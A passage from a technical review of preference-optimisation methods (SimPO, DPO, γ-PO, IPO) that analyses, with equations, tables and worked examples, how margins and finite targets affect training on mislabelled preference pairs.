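|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Length normalisation matters more than the margin. Removing it lowered SimPO's score by 9.6 and 13.0 points, while removing the margin lowered it by 4.7 and 1.2. The 1.2-point drop came in the setup where $\gamma$ was only 0.3. In Mistral-Instruct, SimPO without a margin still beat DPO by 4.1 points, so most of its lead there does not come from $\gamma$.

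The evidence for the margin looks stronger on Mistral-Base, where removing the margin cuts SimPO's lead over DPO from 6.4 points to 1.7. But DPO with length normalisation and no margin scored 21.0%, almost level with full SimPO. Adding a margin to ordinary DPO raised its score by 0.1 points in one setup and lowered it by 3.8 in the other. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from an added margin because the reference model already supplies one for each pair.

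Length normalisation may also matter when labels are systematically wrong because annotators favour long answers. On held-out data, the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The version without normalisation also learned poorly from pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. Normalisation keeps the loss from adding its own length bias, but it doesn't correct the labels, and a model can still learn a length bias from them.

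### What happens as gamma grows

In the Mistral-Base setup, Meng and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept rising with the margin, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread the gaps more widely and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses, which they say can eventually make the model degenerate.

Held-out accuracy and win rate can move differently because accuracy depends on how the model ranks two existing responses, while win rate depends on what it writes itself. A larger gap improves the ranking even if both responses become less probable, and the lost probability has to go to other text. *AlphaPO* (2025) calls this problem likelihood displacement and considers it catastrophic when the probability moves to poor responses. The paper also argues that a controlled amount is useful, and that SimPO controls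 it through early stopping and short training.

So the fall in the win rate is a form of overfitting to the training objective, but training on perfectly labelled pairs would also keep pushing the gap past the point where the model writes best. The rise in held-out accuracy suggests that larger margins did not mainly make the model memorise individual pairs, since memorisation would not help it rank new ones.

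That rise is weaker evidence about flipped labels than it might appear. If a fifth of the held-out labels were flipped at random, an improvement in true accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise measured accuracy only from 68% to 74%. Measured accuracy would still move in the right direction, although learned systematic errors could inflate it. Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure how firmly the model has learned the flipped pairs in its training data. To measure that, the experimenters would need to know which training labels are wrong and count how many of those pairs the model ranks as labelled.

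### Over-optimisation and overconfidence

Later experiments suggest that the learning rate matters at least as much as $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B with SimPO on Reddit summaries, using margins of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for DPO, every version over-optimised, and the likelihood of the training responses fell to extremely low levels, which is associated with worse output. Larger margins made this worse, but it also happened with no margin, so the margin can't be the root cause. At a fifth of that learning rate, SimPO performed much better with margins from 0 to 1.

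Çağatan and Akgün argue that SimPO treats all pairs alike because it has no prior information about their difficulty, so its fixed margin forces the same separation even on pairs where this does harm. Their explanation would also apply to mislabelled pairs, but they did not test this by changing any labels, and they trained only one small model, once per setting.

Meng and colleagues found a similar trade-off after users reported that their released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The starting model scored 26.0% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2, 78.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K and 61.7% on the knowledge test MMLU. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6%, while GSM8K was 77.0% and MMLU 62.3%. Doubling the learning rate raised AlpacaEval 2 to 53.7%, but GSM8K fell to 57.4% and MMLU to 54.9%. Google's Gemma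 2 showed almost no such decline at any of three learning rates, so the decline depends on the starting model as well as on the loss function.

An obvious remedy is to add a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, which a large margin lowers. Adding it raised the Llama 3 model's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% in a separate evaluation, but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%. Another drawback is that, for a flipped pair, the term increases the absolute probability of the worse response.

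Huang and colleagues also compared SimPO with DPO on the 22,267 factual questions they used to test their ceiling on the gap. They trained a Mistral-7B chat model on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one pass, with $\gamma=1$ for SimPO. A confident error is again a wrong answer given with at least 95% confidence, and calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
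|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |

SimPO made only 46 more confident errors than DPO, or 0.2% of the questions, though Huang and colleagues call its overconfidence severe. The loss of accuracy is clearer. They blame the constant margin, which they say continually pushes likelihoods apart. This fits poorly with their finding that SimPO widened the gap between the two most likely candidates for an answer's first token by less than DPO did. They also tested only one value of $\gamma$, so the experiment can't separate the margin's effect from the effects of length normalisation and the missing reference model.

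### Evidence on label quality

In a later experiment, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst of the five Llama 3 responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 44.7% to 53.7% for SimPO, from 40.3% to 48.2% for DPO and from 35.6% to 46.8% for IPO. If SimPO's margin had protected it from PairRM's mistakes, SimPO should have gained less than DPO from better labels, but it gained slightly more. The comparison is rough, because ArmoRM often changes which responses are paired as well as how they are labelled, and Meng and colleagues changed SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at the same time.

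*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* tests SimPO on deliberately flipped labels, but it compares SimPO with other methods rather than across values of $\gamma$. No published experiment seems to vary both $\gamma$ and the noise rate.

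## Margins estimated by a model for each pair

SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, and Llama 2 took its margins from annotators' ratings. A model can instead estimate a margin for each pair, usually from the gap it has learned so far. Estimated margins could protect against flipped pairs, because a negative gap is some evidence that the label is wrong and would justify a small or negative margin. But most of these methods never let the margin fall below zero, and some raise it on pairs where the model contradicts the label. Only the γ-PO experiments include deliberately flipped labels. The other results come from ordinary preference data, although one group also checked its human labels against GPT-4's.

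### How γ-PO sets its margins

γ-PO, the method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, starts from a constant $\gamma_0$ and redistributes it among the pairs. It repeats three steps throughout training:

1. Compute the gap of each pair in the batch, and add recent gaps from a queue, because one batch is a small sample.
2. Choose margins $\gamma_i$ that average $\gamma_0$ and minimise the objective below.
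3. Update the model with the loss $-\log\sigma(g_i-\gamma_i)$.

The objective in the second step is

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma(g_i-\gamma_i)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \gamma_i=n\,p_i\,\gamma_0$$

$p_i$ is a pair's share of the total margin, $p_0$ gives every pair an equal share, and the KL term penalises unequal shares. The first term shifts margin away from pairs with small or negative gaps, because lowering their margins reduces the loss most. A larger $\tau$ keeps the margins closer to $\gamma_0$.

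Setting the derivative to zero shows how the margin depends on the gap:

$$\gamma_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma_0}{\tau}\,\sigma(\gamma_i-g_i)\right)$$

The factor $\sigma(\gamma_i-g_i)$ is the pair's gradient weight. Ambiguous pairs and pairs that the model ranks against their labels have high weights, so they get smaller margins than clear pairs. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin in a batch is at most $\exp(\gamma_0/\tau)$ times the smallest.

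The published settings make that limit very tight. For Mistral, $\gamma_0$ is 0.15 and $\tau$ is 10, so the margins can differ by at most 1.5%. The limits for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are 2.5%, 4% and 11%. The listed values may be $\gamma_0/\beta$ rather than $\gamma_0$, since Meng and colleagues used a margin of 3 with $\beta=10$ on similar Llama 3 data. In that case, the limits would be 4% for Mistral, 28% for Gemma, 49% for Llama and a factor of 2.7 for Qwen. Either way, adjusting the margins changes a pair's gradient weight on Mistral by less than 0.004.

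The same procedure works with SimPO's length-averaged scores (γ-SimPO) and with DPO's implicit rewards (γ-DPO). DPO's gaps start at zero, so γ-DPO gives all pairs the same margin at first, whereas γ-SimPO's margins can reflect the starting model's probabilities from the first step.

The γ-PO paper also presents the method as a form of label smoothing that smooths ambiguous pairs more. Label smoothing trains on a mixture of each label and its opposite. The derivation equates the values of the two losses, not their gradients. For a pair with a small positive gap and a below-average margin, its formula gives a negative amount of smoothing, which contradicts the claim.

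### γ-PO with clean and flipped labels

The experiments used four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and preference pairs built with ArmoRM, which Meng and colleagues also used for their relabelled data. Each score below is the average of three win rates: the length-corrected and raw rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the rate on Arena-Hard.

| Model | SimPO | γ-SimPO | DPO | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
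| Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.2 | 46.0 | 39.5 | 45.7 |

γ-PO improved the average in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.2 points. The gains are large for such small differences between margins, so some may have another cause. The search for SimPO's margin started at 0.3, whereas γ-SimPO used 0.15 on Mistral, and a smaller average margin may account for part of the lead. γ-DPO adds a margin to a loss that had none, and there was no comparison with a constant margin in DPO. Gemma's results do suggest that some variation helps, because they improved as $\tau$ rose to 20 and then declined as the margins became more nearly constant.

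The noise test flipped 10% or 20% of the Mistral labels at random. It also included two other modifications of SimPO: rSimPO, which corrects the loss using an assumed flip rate, and β-SimPO, which adjusts $\beta$ according to the gap.

| Share of labels flipped | SimPO | rSimPO | β-SimPO | γ-SimPO | γ-SimPO's lead over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
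| 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

γ-SimPO scored highest at every noise rate, but it also lost the most. With 20% of labels flipped, its average was 4.3 points lower than on clean data, compared with 3.8 for SimPO, 3.3 for β-SimPO and 3.0 for rSimPO. Its lead over SimPO in the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2, while its lead on Arena-Hard grew from 2.2 to 3.2. The standard error of the AlpacaEval 2 rate is about 1.4 points, so small changes in the lead mean little. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* interprets the result as robustness to flips, but a method that resisted them should have lost less than SimPO. The advantage seems to be one that γ-SimPO already had on clean labels.

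### Margins from ten reward models

A margin that can go negative offers more protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human labels in different random orders. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with a tenth held out. A pair's preference strength is its average gap across the ten models:

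$$\hat\mu=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\big(r_j(x,y_c)-r_j(x,y_r)\big)$$

The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on them. Wang and colleagues then used $\hat\mu$ as the margin for a new reward model. They state no lower limit, so the margin can be negative. Their printed formula puts $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient, so it is presumably a misprint for $-\log\sigma(g-\hat\mu)$.

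With that loss, three of their example pairs would start training with very different gradient weights. One they classify as mislabelled has a strength of −5.86 and would get a weight of 0.003. A near-tie between two clarifying questions about a running routine has a strength of 0.0027 and would get a weight of 0.50. The third pair, in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address, has a strength of 9.16 and would get a weight of almost 1.

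A signed margin can also stop flipped pairs from dominating the gradient. If the margin equals the model's current gap, every pair has a weight of one half, so all pairs count equally, as they would under a linear loss. In the earlier example with one flipped pair in ten, this margin reduces the flipped pairs' share of the gradient from 69% to 10%, which is their share of the data.

The reported results for the margin are less impressive. On the tenth of the data with the highest strengths, the margin alone improved performance only slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the responses already differing widely. Combining it with softened labels worked much better there. On all the data, they found that the margin clearly improved performance, and they recommend it for general use. On pairs ranked between 30% and 40% from the bottom, where the responses barely differ, the margin helped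 slightly.

They then tested whether the reward models were learning wrong labels, using three validation sets: the original human labels, GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and the pairs on which both agreed. The plain model and the model with only a margin did best on the original labels, but their accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. Three other versions were more stable: one flipped suspect labels, one flipped them and added margins, and one softened the labels of pairs with negative strength and added margins.

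Wang and colleagues conclude that the plain and margin models overfitted to noise. However, no model can predict random flips in held-out data, so the higher accuracy on the original labels must reflect patterns that the annotators shared. These patterns could be systematic errors or preferences on which people and GPT-4 differ.

Training language models against the reward models, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, showed the same contrast. Late in training, drift rose rapidly and erratically with the plain and margin reward models, but steadily with the versions that used corrected or softened labels. The margin's weak protection is surprising if strongly suspect pairs started with weights near zero. Many wrong labels may have had strengths near or above zero, or the code may have differed from the formula.

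A negative margin weakens the push towards the worse response in a mislabelled pair, whereas flipping the label reverses it. If the model is right about the error, the flipped pair becomes useful training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the two tenths of the data with the lowest preference strength, accuracy on held-out labels was worse than chance. Flipping the labels in those tenths improved accuracy.

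### Larger margins for doubtful pairs

Other researchers assume that a low gap marks a difficult pair and increase its margin. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, use the average gap in each batch, $\mu_B$, as a simple measure of the model's confidence:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(g-\mu_B) & \text{if } g<\mu_B\\ -\log\sigma(g) & \text{if } g\ge\mu_B\end{cases}$$

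When the average gap is positive, a flipped pair with a negative gap gets a stronger push than under the plain loss. As the model improves, the average rises, and so does the margin on every pair whose gap is below it. In the example with one flipped pair in ten, the average gap is 2.4 and the flipped pairs supply 70% of the push, about the same as under the plain loss. Qin and colleagues say that margins help reduce the effects of noisy data, but did not test this by flipping labels.

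The method raised accuracy on ordinary held-out labels in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The gains ranged from 0.03 to 6.31 points, with a median of 0.7.

| Reward model | Anthropic dialogues | OpenAssistant | Reddit summaries | Average gain over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 58.9 → 65.2 | 70.6 → 73.1 | 61.4 → 61.7 | 2.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 69.4 → 70.0 | 75.8 → 76.8 | 67.1 → 67.2 | 0.5 |
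| Pythia-1.4B | 67.6 → 68.5 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 62.6 → 63.6 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.4 → 68.7 | 74.9 → 76.8 | 65.3 → 65.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-7B | 71.7 → 72.0 | 77.7 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.9 | 0.4 |

In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) also give hard pairs larger margins. Their margin grows when two responses have similar meanings and the gap between the model's scores for them is low. They report better accuracy on familiar and new kinds of data, and argue that the method reduces overfitting to easy pairs. But if a pair is hard because its label is wrong, the larger margin pushes the model harder towards the error.

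γ-PO lowers the margin on low-gap pairs, while Qin and colleagues and Li and colleagues raise it, yet all three report gains on ordinary data. Better benchmark scores therefore can't show that a margin rule handles wrong labels well.

### When the model has learned the error

Estimating margins from a model trained on the same labels is circular. Once the model has learned a wrong label, the mislabelled pair has a large positive gap and looks reliable. A method that assigns larger margins to pairs with larger gaps then gives this pair a large margin, which makes the error harder to undo.

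Two flipped pairs show the difference. In the first, an annotator accidentally clicked the wrong answer to an arithmetic question. The model has learned arithmetic from other data and favours the correct answer, so the gap is −2. In the second, annotators chose a long, padded answer over a better short one, as they often do in this dataset. The model has learned to favour long answers, so the gap is +2.

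The table assumes that the ten-model average equals the current gap and that most pairs in the batch have a gap of 1. For γ-PO, it uses $\gamma_0=\tau=1$, which lets the margins vary at least as much as they do under any published setting.

| Margin rule | Accidental click: margin | Accidental click: push | Learned length bias: margin | Learned length bias: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
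| Constant margin | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.27 |
| γ-PO | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| Batch average, low gaps only | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Signed average of ten models | −2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |

The signed margin nearly halves the push from the accidental click but quadruples the push from the learned bias. Like any method that gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, it also weakens correct labels that could fix the bias. At a gap of −2, it cuts their push from 0.88 to 0.50. γ-PO shows the same pattern much more mildly. Its push is slightly weaker than a constant margin's for the accidental click and slightly stronger for the learned bias, and it is stronger than the plain loss's for both.

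A model's confidence can help identify mislabelled comparisons if the model is usually unsure when it is wrong. *CAMEL* (2026) measures a judge model's confidence by how much more probable the model rates one verdict than the other. On its training examples, wrong verdicts mostly had low confidence, and accuracy rose sharply with confidence. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped independently of the model's own mistakes. If the model is right 95% of the time when confident, 68% of its confident disagreements with the labels are label errors. If it is right 60% of the time when unsure, only 14% of its unsure disagreements are label errors. The independence assumption fails when the model has learned its mistakes from the labels.

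Wang and colleagues found that the plain and margin models reached their highest accuracy on the original validation labels at about 4,500 steps, close to the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined. In longer training runs, accuracy on the training pairs kept improving while validation accuracy stalled or fell. For isolated errors such as the accidental click, margins estimated during the first pass should therefore reflect fewer memorised flips than later estimates. γ-PO recomputes its margins throughout training, so it raises the margin on a flipped pair as the model learns the wrong label.

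A slowly updated copy of the model can delay this problem. DPO-PoP, the method in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, uses such a copy to compute a pair's margin from the model's gap on another pair with a weaker preference. The method treats the margin as a constant when calculating the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits margins to between zero and a chosen maximum, which stabilises training but rules out negative margins. The copy eventually learns the same errors as the main model, and the experiments did not test whether the delay helps with flipped labels.

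Averaging several models offers limited protection. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' experiment differed only in the order of their training data, so averaging can cancel errors due to that order but not errors in the labels they shared. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a label is correct either. Their scores varied most at the two extremes of preference strength, but the standard deviation was only 0.75 on the pair with an average of −5.86. The models could agree just as closely on a wrong answer if they had all learned the same bias from the labels.

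Held-out estimates avoid memorisation because the model has not trained on the pair it judges. Wang and colleagues sorted validation pairs by their average strength across ten reward models and found that GPT-4's choices matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is the best evidence here that a model's estimated margin can identify suspect labels, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases. But the margins used in training came from models that had already seen those pairs, so they could be less accurate. Khorasani and colleagues' five-part split avoids this problem, but a systematic error in all five parts would still affect every model.

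Estimating the margin from something other than the model's reward gap weakens the circularity further. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) does this partly. It sets margins from a reward model's confidence when generating role-play text, but the same model also learns from the preference labels, so its confidence and its reward gap aren't independent.

In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much better the chosen response was, on the same four levels that Llama 2's annotators used. With margins from these ratings, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had rated and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the Anthropic test set. GPT-4 had not been trained to predict the preference labels, so it was better placed to detect a mistake in them. But the lowest rating was "negligibly better / unsure", so no rating could indicate that the rejected response was better.

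## IPO: a finite target for the gap

IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, which is smallest at a finite gap. This finite target limits how strongly a fully trained model can prefer the worse response in a flipped pair, but it doesn't limit the size of the pair's gradient during training. The original evidence for IPO consists of mathematical arguments and small simulations, which used neither language models nor deliberately flipped labels.

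### Why DPO's regularisation can fail

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective. The policy $\pi$ should write responses that people prefer to alternatives drawn from some distribution $\mu$, without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

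Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases. The best policy has the same closed form as in DPO's derivation, with a response's average value of $\Psi$ replacing its reward and $\tau$ replacing $\beta$.

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO corresponds to setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which turns a preference probability back into a difference in rewards. The log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%.

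When people always prefer one response to another, the log-odds are infinite, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model is finite. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, moving all of it to the preferred one adds a penalty of only $\tau\log 2$. No finite $\tau$ can outweigh an infinite reward, so the best policy gives the other response zero probability.

When a dataset has only one label per pair, every preference in it looks unanimous, though unanimous preferences may be rare among people. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. A single label makes the preference look like 100% for whichever response the label favours, and the best DPO policy then gives the other response zero probability at any $\tau$. One time in five, the label comes from the minority, and the policy excludes the response that most people prefer.

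This argument describes the minimum of the loss, and training may stop well before reaching it. Azar and colleagues suggest that pipelines with a separate reward model are less affected because the reward model underfits such data, and they mention early stopping as a partial remedy for DPO. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that with one label per pair, DPO's minimum doesn't depend on the reference model, whereas IPO's does. It adds that early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity also regularise DPO in practice. IPO's advantage should therefore be largest in long training runs.

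### From win rates to a squared loss

IPO sets $\Psi(q)=q$, which cannot exceed 1. A response's reward is then its average win rate $w(y)$ against responses drawn from $\mu$. Comparing the best policy's probabilities for two responses cancels the normalising constant:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\tau}$$

The left-hand side is the gap, measured without DPO's factor $\beta$. The best policy would minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but the win rates needed to compute it are unknown. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing $w(y)-w(y')$ with the label, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, changes the average loss only by a constant, provided that both responses come independently from $\mu$.

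Each preference pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the target for the gap $g$ is $1/\tau$. With the rejected response first, the gap is $-g$ and its target is 0. Averaging the two terms gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(g-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+g^2\Big]=\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term doesn't affect training, so the IPO loss is $\big(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ and the finite target is $\frac{1}{2\tau}$.

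If two responses are equally likely and one always beats the other, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because half the comparisons pit a response against itself and count as draws. The best policy under IPO gives the winner a probability of $\sigma\big(\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)$, which is 88% when $\tau=1/4$ and 62% when $\tau=1$. Under DPO, the probability is 100% in both cases.

Published versions of the loss differ by a constant factor. Azar and colleagues' final formula multiplies the square by $\tau$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) places the coefficient inside the square with a target of one half, which is equivalent to a factor of $\tau^2$. The best gap is the same in every version, but the gradients differ in size. The figures below use the loss without an extra factor.

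### What is bounded

With $\tau=1/4$, the target is 2 and the push on the gap is $2(2-g)$. The next table compares this push with DPO's at the same coefficient, $\beta=1/4$. To put the two losses on a common scale, the last two columns divide each push by its value at a gap of zero, where training starts.

| Gap | IPO push | IPO push relative to start | DPO push relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
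| −2 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| +4 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.54 |

IPO stops widening the gap at a point where DPO still pushes at three quarters of its starting strength. But when the gap is negative, as it is on a flipped pair that the model still ranks correctly, IPO pushes harder than DPO.

The word "bounded" can therefore describe several properties of a loss, and IPO has only some of them.

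| Quantity | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| $\Psi$, applied to a preference probability | Unbounded | Between 0 and 1 |
| Best gap for a pair with one label | Infinite | $1/(2\tau)$ |
| Loss as the gap becomes more negative | Grows without limit, about linearly | Grows without limit, as a square |
| Size of the gradient | Never exceeds $\beta$ | No limit |
| Change in the gradient from one flip | Always $\beta$ | Always $2/\tau$ |

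The last row follows from comparing the two possible labels. Let $d$ be the gap in favour of the better response. The correct label gives the loss $\big(d-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ and the wrong one gives $\big(d+\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. Their derivatives differ by $2/\tau$ at every $d$, or 8 in the example. With Azar and colleagues' extra factor, the difference is 2 for every $\tau$.

IPO bounds the gap that a fully trained model reaches on a mislabelled pair, but not the pair's gradient, which can be arbitrarily large. Flipping the label changes that gradient by a limited amount, but this is also true of plain DPO. Both losses are linear-odd, the property that earlier theory links to approximate robustness against label noise.

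### A flipped pair seen once

Suppose a flipped pair appears once in the dataset and the model can adjust that pair's gap independently of the others. Training with $\tau=1/4$ ends at a gap of 2 in favour of the worse response, so the odds of writing it instead of the better one are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference model. The implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, as it would under DPO, but by a limited amount.

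The limit has no effect early in training. If the gap starts at −2 and moves at a speed equal to the relative push in the table, IPO erases the correct ranking in 1.4 units of time and DPO in 1.8. DPO then needs another 2.3 units to reach +2, whereas IPO slows down as it approaches the target. Twenty units after crossing zero, the gap is still 2 under IPO but about 8.7 under DPO, and a gap of 8.7 multiplies the odds by roughly 6,000. A short run may therefore end before the finite target has made much difference.

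The squared loss can also give flipped pairs a larger share of the total push. Suppose one pair in ten is flipped and the model ranks every pair correctly with a gap of 1.9, just short of the target. Under IPO, the clean pairs then exert almost no push, while each flipped pair is 3.9 away from its own target. The flipped pairs supply 81% of the total push, compared with 15% under DPO with the same coefficient. If all the gaps must move together, the model settles at a gap of 1.6 and still ranks the pairs correctly. But if the model can tell the pairs apart, most of its remaining learning goes into fitting the wrong labels.

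A larger $\tau$ reduces the final error from a flipped label, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels. With $\tau=1$, the target is 0.5, and a fully fitted pair multiplies the odds by only 1.65 whether its label is flipped or correct, because IPO cannot distinguish the two. Its pull-back also restrains clean pairs whose gap exceeds the target, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

### The bandit experiments

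Azar and colleagues tested their argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions without prompts or text. In the main experiments, the policy was three adjustable numbers, which a softmax turned into probabilities for actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. They trained it with DPO and IPO for 18,000 steps, using several values of $\tau$ and ten random seeds. Each step used nine preferences sampled from a tiny dataset.

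In the first dataset, $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$, once each. DPO moved towards choosing $a$ with certainty, however large $\tau$ was. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as $\tau$ increased. Minimising its loss with $\tau=1$ gives probabilities of 45% for $a$, 32% for $b$ and 23% for $c$.

By the same calculation, if the true order is $a$, $b$, $c$ and the label between $a$ and $b$ is flipped, DPO moves towards choosing $b$ with certainty. IPO with $\tau=1$ gives $b$ 45% and still gives $a$, the better action, 32%. If the label between $a$ and $c$ is flipped instead, the three preferences form a cycle, and the best policy under either method gives all three actions equal probability.

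In the second dataset, one action never wins. Azar and colleagues included no comparison between $a$ and $c$, and found that DPO pushed that action's probability to zero at every $\tau$, while IPO lowered it gradually, depending on $\tau$. They consider this DPO failure more common in real data, because many responses appear only once or twice and may never win a comparison. The dataset as printed contains $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, which couldn't produce this result because $c$ doesn't appear. The second preference was presumably $b$ over $c$.

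Their last experiment used four actions with known preference probabilities, and some of the preferences were cyclic. The fourth action beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that with $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO the first, and they attribute this to the extreme 99% preference. The result is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss. If every pair is sampled equally often, the policies that minimise the DPO and IPO losses both rank the actions by average win rate, so both methods should favour the fourth. Uneven sampling or some other unstated detail might explain the reported result.

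These experiments show that $\tau$ controls how far IPO moves from the reference policy, but $\tau$ has to be large enough. Hu, He and Wipf repeated the three-action test with true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and a coefficient of $10^{-5}$. DPO and IPO both converged to always choosing the most popular action. At that setting, the IPO target is 50,000, which is too large to limit the policy in practice.

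### When the reference model ranks the pair wrongly

With a finite target, a model can fit a correct label perfectly and still favour the rejected response. The gap measures change from the reference model, so at zero loss the trained model's log-ratio of chosen to rejected probability is the reference model's log-ratio plus $\frac{1}{2\tau}$. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that, the trained model still favours it, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one and the target is 2, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable at zero loss.

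DPO has no such limit in theory, but in practice it also rarely overturned the reference model's ranking. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked against their labels. The researchers trained no models with IPO, so the experiment doesn't show which loss corrects more rankings.

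The same limit can help when a label is flipped. If the reference model makes the better response 20 times as probable as the worse one, fully fitting the wrong label reduces that ratio to 2.7. The implicit reward then ranks the pair wrongly, but the model is still more likely to write the better response.

How often this helps depends on how often the reference model ranks pairs correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested 14 open models on Anthropic's held-out pairs and found that the chosen response had the higher total probability only 46 to 47% of the time. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the figure to between 49% and 53%. Even allowing for some wrong labels, rankings this close to chance offer little protection against flipped labels.

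Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair according to the reference model's log-ratio. A larger target would let a correct label overcome the reference model's strong wrong ranking, but it would also let a flipped label overcome a strong correct one, because the formula treats both disagreements the same way.

### Weak and strong preferences

IPO's target, like SimPO's margin, is the same for near-ties and clear-cut pairs. In the example, the gap for a flipped pair of either kind ends at +2.

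The equal targets matter less when the same comparison receives many labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses IPO with known preference probabilities and shows, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that the optimal gaps follow average win rates. For two responses with $\tau=1/4$, a 60% preference gives a gap of 0.4, an 80% preference gives 1.2 and a unanimous one gives 2. With one label per pair, however, a model can recover these differences only by learning from similar pairs.

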